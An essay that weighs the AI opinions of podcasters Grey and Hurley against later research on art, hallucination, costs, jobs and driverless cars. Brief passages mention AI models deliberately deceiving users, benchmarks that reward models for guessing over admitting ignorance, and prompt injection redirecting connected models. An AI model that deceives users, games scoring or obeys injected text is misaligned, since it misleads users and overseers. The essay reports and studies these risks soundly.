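Hurley has never tried to put odds on extinction. In October 2022 he was more worried that people would stop learning to make things. His example in *AI Art Will Make Marionettes Of Us All* was someone copying the *Mona Lisa* by hand. Even a halfway successful copy takes practice, and the painter can use that skill on their own pictures. Someone who types a description into an image generator gets a picture but hardly any of the skill. Hurley thinks practising something and getting better at it is part of being human, even if it's only for fun, and he asked why he didn't just give his game controller to a robot and watch it play.

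Hurley also thinks a work matters because people made it. A YouTube commenter was looking forward to typing in a request and getting a film that didn't exist yet, and Hurley couldn't think of anything worse. He likes the thought that someone working on a film had an idea that changed a shot. By August 2024 he was also complaining that AI companies take other people's work from the internet, call this fair use, and then want to profit from the result.

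Authors have since taken the argument about money to court. In June 2025 the US judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but had no right to build a library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The settlement doesn't resolve Hurley's complaint, which was about fairness, because an author whose book Anthropic bought second-hand got nothing.

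Some evidence suggests that people do care who made a work. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) showed non-experts poems by famous poets and ChatGPT's imitations of them. The readers did slightly worse than chance at telling the two apart and tended to prefer the imitations, but they rated a poem lower if they had been told that AI wrote it. So Hurley's preference is common, but it protects human artists only if audiences know whether a work was made by AI.

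His worry about lost skills is harder to judge. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the late 1990s, and people still enjoy getting better at chess, so they will probably go on drawing for pleasure. But it's less clear who will pay beginners to draw, and many professionals learned their trade on small paid jobs.

Grey finds talk of "our humanity" hard to define, but he agreed with more of this than his gloomier reputation suggests. Neither man accepted that writing prompts would be the new artistry. Grey compared prompt writing to the period in chess when a person and a computer playing together could beat the best computer. He had always expected that the person would eventually add nothing.

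Both men also disliked the imitation of living people. Grey had seen a demonstration of a voice assistant that used a famous actress's voice without her knowledge, and it made him very uncomfortable. Neither objected to the AI-made Darth Vader voice, because James Earl Jones had agreed to it. They also didn't mind imitations of Leonardo or Shakespeare, though they couldn't say how long someone has to have been dead before imitating them is acceptable.

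Grey added his own argument about the artist's right to say no. A machine that will make anything in an artist's style does so regardless of what the artist has chosen not to make. Grey had just abandoned a fully storyboarded video of 20 or 30 minutes because it broke some of his private rules, even though he thought the audience would have liked it. Similarly, Tolkien began a sequel to *The Lord of the Rings* but stopped because an adventure story set after the magic had gone wasn't what he wanted his world to be about.

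Grey's other example was Hayao Miyazaki. He thought people would spoil Miyazaki's films for themselves if they could have one made about anything they wanted. In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a better image generator, and many people promptly posted family photos on social media redrawn in the style of Miyazaki's studio.

### Text or pictures?

Hurley dreaded image generators more than ChatGPT. He thought anyone could roughly match ChatGPT's answers with an hour on Google. Grey replied on Cortex in January 2023 that people judging a new technology should ask whether it does something new and also whether it makes an existing task much faster or cheaper. Hurley objected that ChatGPT wasn't cheaper. Grey conceded that it cost OpenAI a lot to run, but it was cheap for users, and he thought it would still be cheaper at scale.

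Grey had already come across a case on Hacker News, a discussion site, where an article turned out to be ChatGPT's work. Its author explained in the comments that the ideas were his and ChatGPT had only supplied the words. Grey thought this was hilarious and didn't accept that the man had written it. But he could see that someone working this way could publish far more articles.

Grey was right about the cost. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compares the prices of models that match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a standard test of knowledge. The price fell from $20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) in November 2022 to seven cents by October 2024.

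*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) gives a rough comparison of how text and image generators affected freelance work. It tracked job advertisements on a large online platform until July 2023. After ChatGPT came out, advertisements for writing and coding fell by 21% compared with those for jobs that relied more on manual skills. After the image generators came out, advertisements for image-making fell by 17%. These are short-term results from one platform, but they don't support the idea that text generators were the lesser threat.

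The same economics now apply to podcasting, Hurley's own job. In 2022 he listened to parts of a fake interview between Joe Rogan and Steve Jobs and felt more secure, because he couldn't see who would want it. Grey thought the quality hardly mattered, since it was a proof of concept and such things only get better. In September 2025 *The Hollywood Reporter* described Inception Point AI, a company that was putting out about 3,000 AI-made podcast episodes a week for a dollar or less each. It could profit from an episode with about twenty listeners.

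An audience of twenty doesn't threaten Cortex, whose listeners come for Hurley and Grey in particular. Hurley may well be right about his own listeners but wrong about the market, because at that price a company doesn't need many listeners.

### Do errors hold AI back?

By August 2024 both men thought hallucinations would persist. ChatGPT had recently given Hurley broken links, and he didn't think anyone could fix the problem in "the realistic future". Grey went further on Cortex, calling it unsolvable and saying that several papers, which he didn't name, had formally proved this.

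He may have been thinking of *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), in which Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli do prove something of the kind. Their argument works roughly like this:

1. Put all the possible language models in a numbered list, and all the possible questions in another.
2. Define the correct answer to question 1 as something that model 1 doesn't say. Define the correct answer to question 2 as something that neither model 1 nor model 2 says, and so on down the list.
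3. Model 1 is then wrong about every question, model 2 is wrong from question 2 onwards, and model 50 is wrong from question 50 onwards. Every model on the list makes infinitely many mistakes.

The proof is sound, but its "correct answers" are defined only to make the models wrong. It shows that no model can be right about everything conceivable, not how often one will be wrong about, say, what Apple did in 2014. It also counts any output except the correct answer as a hallucination, even "I don't know".

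*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, is more useful on this point. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the researchers expect a model that has had only its initial training to be wrong about at least a fifth of birthdays. Later training could teach it to say when it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for saying "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing.

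They suggest telling the model how confident it must be to answer and taking points off for mistakes. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is three points when *t* is 75%. If the model is 60% sure, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so it should decline. At 80%, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it should answer.

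OpenAI published a comparison alongside the paper. On a test of obscure facts, its older o4-mini model almost never declined to answer and got 75% of the questions wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined about half the questions and got 26% wrong, while getting nearly as many right as o4-mini. Grey's "unsolvable" was therefore too strong. Developers can reduce false answers by making models admit ignorance more often, although a model that declines half the questions has obvious drawbacks.

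Grey also made the much bigger claim that there was "a kind of math proof" that nobody can ever be certain what such a system is doing internally, or whether it is deliberately deceiving its user. Neither paper proves this. The nearest well-known result is Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, which rules out any general method for deciding how every possible program will behave. The theorem applies equally to hand-written programs, and it doesn't stop anyone from checking a particular program.

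Grey's claim is closer to the truth for now. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside a version of Claude. They found one way that hallucinations start. The model declines by default to answer questions about people, but a familiar name switches this off, sometimes even when the model has no other information about the person. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers can therefore learn something about what a model is doing, but they are far from being able to rule out deception.

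Hurley and Grey drew opposite conclusions from the errors. Hurley thought they would slow AI down, because people forgive mistakes in each other but want computers to be perfect. He argued that few businesses would hand everything over to something that makes things up. Grey was surprised by this, though he thought it was probably right for some uses. He expected companies to connect the systems to everything anyway, which alarmed him. Prompt injection, in which hidden text redirects a model that reads it, becomes more dangerous with every account or program the model can use.

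Lawyers are a difficult case for Hurley's argument, since they have good reasons to avoid mistakes. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers for submitting cases that ChatGPT had invented, and newspapers around the world covered it. Even so, by the end of 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 court cases involving similar invented material. Many people evidently don't demand perfection from a tool that saves them time. Hurley's argument works better for systems that companies would have to run unsupervised.

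They agreed on one reason to prefer human mistakes. Grey pointed out that society has power over people and can even imprison them, whereas a computer doesn't care if it is switched off. That is true, but there is usually a company behind the computer that can be held responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

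### Creation from zero

Hurley had softened towards AI by August 2024, but he still thought it was wrong to use it to make a whole work from a short request, and he hadn't seen any results he would want to use. People kept telling him they wanted AI to make a better *Star Wars*, and he doubted they knew what they were asking for. He expected AI to be most useful as another tool for people who were already making something.

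Grey said he had never wanted Hurley to be right so much. He didn't think AI had to improve for very long before it became useful for creating things from scratch. He expected this to happen in programming, once people no longer needed even the little Python he knew.

This has largely happened. Developers now use coding agents, programs in which a language model writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison writes of a "November inflection point" and says that the bottleneck has moved to testing. Alexis Madrigal, a host on the California radio station KQED, said on air that people he knows felt December 2025 was a sea change, because they could now code in English instead of the computer's own language.

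Beginners can't easily tell whether working software is also safe, and they may not know to ask for security. Lovable is a service that builds web apps from a description. In spring 2025 an engineer at Replit, one of its competitors, checked 1,645 apps made with Lovable and found that 170 exposed users' personal information to anyone who looked.

The Remote Labor Index tests more widely how well AI agents create work from a brief. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, including animation, architectural drawings, video games and data analysis. The average project took a person about 29 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would find the agent's work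 at least as good.

At first the best agent scored 2.5%, which supported Hurley's doubt about usefulness. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These later scores weaken that doubt considerably. But agents still fall short on most of the projects, and a client who can't tell which ones has to check them all. The briefs are also far more detailed than "make me a better *Star Wars*", and the index leaves out work that involves going back and forth with the client.

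Hurley's objection was only partly about usefulness. If he thinks it is wrong to make a film without people, a better film won't change his mind. His own habits have stayed close to what he said in 2024. Two AI features he likes both work on conversations that people have already had. On Max Frequency in 2026, he called the chapter markers that Spotify's AI adds to podcasts "surprisingly good". It makes more chapters than he would, but usually includes the ones he would choose. He also likes automatic transcripts because people can search them for something they half remember. Relay couldn't afford to clean up transcripts when it had to arrange its own.

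### How fast will jobs go?

When ChatGPT came out, Hurley felt that AI might replace everything at any moment. By August 2024 he was still sure that people would lose jobs, but expected fewer losses than he had feared, partly because the technology seemed less good than it had at first and partly because of public resistance. He thought Disney could have replaced all its animators more easily in January 2023 than in January 2025, because people had since made up their minds about what was acceptable.

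Grey's rule was never to bet against economics. He believed that the faster and cheaper option wins, though he had learned that it takes longer than he expects. He was already pretty sure that Claude could do the jobs of some people he knew. He attributed the delay more to "civilizational inertia" than to disapproval. In his view, organisations don't change what still works, so new organisations that never had the old jobs gradually replace them.

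The figures for late 2026 look more like inertia than firm resistance to AI. *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, and the share is rising gradually. It is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The Bureau counts software companies as publishers, so this probably reflects how easily software firms can adopt AI more than whether readers accept it. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day.

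Researchers disagreed in 2025 about AI's effect on jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP and found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. They found no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. This fits Grey's account quite well, since a company that doesn't want to fire anyone can stop hiring instead.

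The Budget Lab at Yale, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), looked at the whole US workforce and found no clear disruption since ChatGPT. Both findings can be true, because young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. Both studies came out before the coding agents of that winter, so neither shows how the newer systems affect employment.

Hurley and Grey had more years of evidence for judging *Humans Need Not Apply*, which Grey rewatched on the morning of the August 2024 recording. He thought physical automation was late, except in warehouses. Software had also disappointed him for years, until progress suddenly sped up in the last two. In 2014 he had imagined that within ten years he would be able to order a driverless car as easily as a taxi. He spent much of 2024 in Phoenix, where Waymo's driverless taxis were everywhere, often carrying what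 looked like a family of tourists filming the empty driver's seat, but he was too busy to try one.

Grey said "the wrongest thing" in the video was his claim that driverless cars don't need to be perfect, only better than people. He now thinks people would rather take a bigger risk they control than a smaller one they don't. Hurley thought people want someone to blame after a crash, and it's hard to blame an algorithm. He admitted that self-driving cars make him uneasy and that he couldn't say why.

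The experience of Cruise, Waymo's main American rival, supports them. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over and dragged her about twenty feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's permit, partly because the company hadn't been open about the dragging, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on driverless taxis in December 2024. The human driver, who fled, received far less attention.

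Waymo has done much better. In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless trips with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. In February 2026 Waymo said it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. People ride in its cars even though they aren't perfect, so Grey may have been too quick to disown his line. People seem to accept cars that are a lot better than human drivers, at least in the cities where they have got used to them, though being a little better probably wasn't enough.
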